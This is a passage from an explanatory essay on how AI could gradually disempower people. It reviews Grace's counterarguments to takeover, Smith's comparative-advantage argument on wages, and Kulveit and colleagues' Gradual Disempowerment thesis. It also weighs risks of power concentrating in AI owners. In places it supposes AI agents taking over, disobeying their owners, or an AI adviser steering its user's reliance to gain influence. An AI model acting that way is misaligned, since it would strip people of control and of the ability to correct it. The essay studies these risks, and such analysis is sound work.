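AI tools can weaken people's influence too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well than purely human work did. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a related problem mathematically. An AI adviser's advice can change how much a person relies on it, so a system that only gives advice can still gain influence over its user.

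### Whether more intelligence brings more power

Grace also doubted that greater intelligence reliably brings power. In the AI Impacts list she pointed out that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty bring power too, and AI systems might have little of these. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

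She thinks people are powerful mainly because they share what they learn and accumulate it over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can buy drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. So a single AI system that is somewhat smarter than any person should not be able to outdo a whole society.

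This is a good argument against a takeover by one clever machine, but it makes a takeover more plausible when there is a great deal of AI. If power comes from many minds sharing what they know, AI systems that together do a thousand times as much thinking as humanity could have much more power than humanity. Grace guessed that they would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what people have written down. They might still miss things that people learn only by living and working with others. People could also refuse to give them jobs, rights or positions of trust.

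For some tasks, extra thinking hardly helps. Nobody can do better than a draw at tic-tac-toe against a perfect player, and Grace suggested that forks may already be 95% as good as they can be. But in a contest, the prize goes to whoever is better, even if only slightly. An AI prosecutor might gain nothing against an equally good AI defence lawyer, but would probably beat a human one. Elections, lawsuits and wars are all contests, so these limits do little to protect people in the struggles that matter most for influence.

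Grace's last counterargument is that the usual case for AI risk seems to apply to corporations as well. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual could, yet people have mostly kept them under control. As a possible reply, she notes that corporations are made of people, who can rein them in to some extent. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her list point by point and argued that AI systems' values could differ from human ones by more than people commonly acknowledge.

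### Whether a wage preserves influence

Human staff can restrain a corporation only while it employs them. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks companies might keep employing people and paying them well even if AI becomes better than humans at everything. He made this argument in 2024 and reposted it with clarifications two years later on his blog, Noahpinion, as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

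It relies on comparative advantage, the idea that workers should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still needs a secretary, because every hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor can produce $200 worth of medical work in an hour's appointment. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever else the doctor can do in that hour, which is worth less than $200. So the doctor keeps the job, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing it.

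Smith says this argument holds however much cheap AI there is, because a richer society has more valuable things for AI to do, so using it for a minor task always means giving up something better. But the argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Computing power qualifies, but energy and land don't, because people need them too.

Horses show what can happen without such a limit. They could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable elsewhere, and their numbers fell sharply. AI could likewise make energy so expensive that people couldn't afford food. Smith expects most governments would prevent that, and in the repost he calls for some kind of limit on data centres. He says only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible. He also cites an economic model by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse,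 though not to zero, when machines take over the last tasks that only people could do.

Even if he is right about jobs, workers could lose most of their bargaining power. If the doctor in his example refuses to work, output falls from $2,200 to $2,000, or about 9%. By contrast, a hospital that depends entirely on human doctors has to close if they all strike. Physical bottlenecks would help workers keep some of this power, but only as long as the scarce work required humans.

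*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and well off but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation is heading. By its definition, the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. Good wages wouldn't rule out such a loss, but votes, property and legal rights might, as long as governments and courts still respected them.

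### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and other institutions might stop serving people even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. According to the paper, institutions serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. The paper suggests that this need may matter even more than elections, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

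People supply most of the economy's labour and do most of the buying. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of America's national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the total. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI did the work, much less of the money would go to workers.

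Wages could rise a lot while this happened. The table shows labour's share of income if it starts at 60%, the number of workers stays the same, and the economy grows faster than wages.

| Size of the economy | Average wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| today's | today's | 60% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 18% |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6% |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 0.6% |

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than before but have less and less say in what the economy produces. It could turn into absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs, if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Smith's horses illustrate this danger.

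Governments also depend on people for taxes, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and productive. They need soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. Some states with large oil revenues need little tax from their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect elsewhere. Automated police and armies would remove the need for human cooperation, and better surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect.

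Some researchers make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that badly harmed whole communities tended to disappear with those communities. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep ideas in circulation without people.

People could lose power even if AI does exactly what its owners ask. A company might tell its AI to cut costs, and the AI might replace the staff, who could then no longer strike. A government might tell its AI to prevent riots, and if it succeeded, people would lose some of their power to protest. Owners who wanted to keep people involved in decisions would be under pressure to let AI decide, because competitors that did so would be faster and cheaper.

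One obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the decline in human influence, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the decline.

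The comparison with oil states is only partly convincing. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that well-established institutions can survive when a government has plenty of income besides taxes. But Norway still needs its people to work in its hospitals, courts and army, and there is no example yet of a government that hardly needs its people at all.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A financial crash or political backlash could halt it for a while, which might give people time to strengthen their position while institutions still needed them.

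The change may also be sudden. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), where firms use both people and machines, they can reduce the human share of their workforce little by little as AI improves. But where each firm uses only people or only machines, the all-human firms can disappear suddenly once AI becomes the cheaper way to produce, and people would have much less warning.

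### A few people in charge

If AI always obeyed its owners, AI agents would be much less likely to take over, but a few people could gain enormous power. If AI did 100 times as much thinking as humans and one company directed half of it, that company would direct 50 times as much thinking as all humans do. The hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes would at first belong to whoever had trained the system.

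Smith worries that most people might get a small pay rise while a few owners of AI infrastructure become quadrillionaires. But he doubts that these owners could use robot armies to overthrow governments and let most people starve, because societies don't seem to allow such things.

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues gives a reason to be less confident. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could turn against them. A ruler whose army and police were automated and reliable would have much less to fear. Societies have usually stopped a few people from taking everything, but that may be weak evidence about a future in which those few don't need anyone else.

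In Grace's comparison, thinking directed by a few owners still counts as under human control, but it may not lead to a good future. If a small group made every important decision, almost everyone else would lose the chance to bring about what they value. That might not cause extinction by itself, but a group that no longer needed other people's work or consent would have little reason to share power.

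The owners might not keep control for long either. If they checked every decision, they could fall behind rivals who left more to AI, and if they stopped checking, their AI systems would in practice be making the decisions.

Efforts to reduce one of these dangers can make another worse. If only one or two closely supervised companies ran the most capable systems, disobedient agents would be easier to notice, but those companies would direct more of the world's thinking. Letting anyone download and run the best models would spread control, but a dangerous system would be harder to find and shut down.
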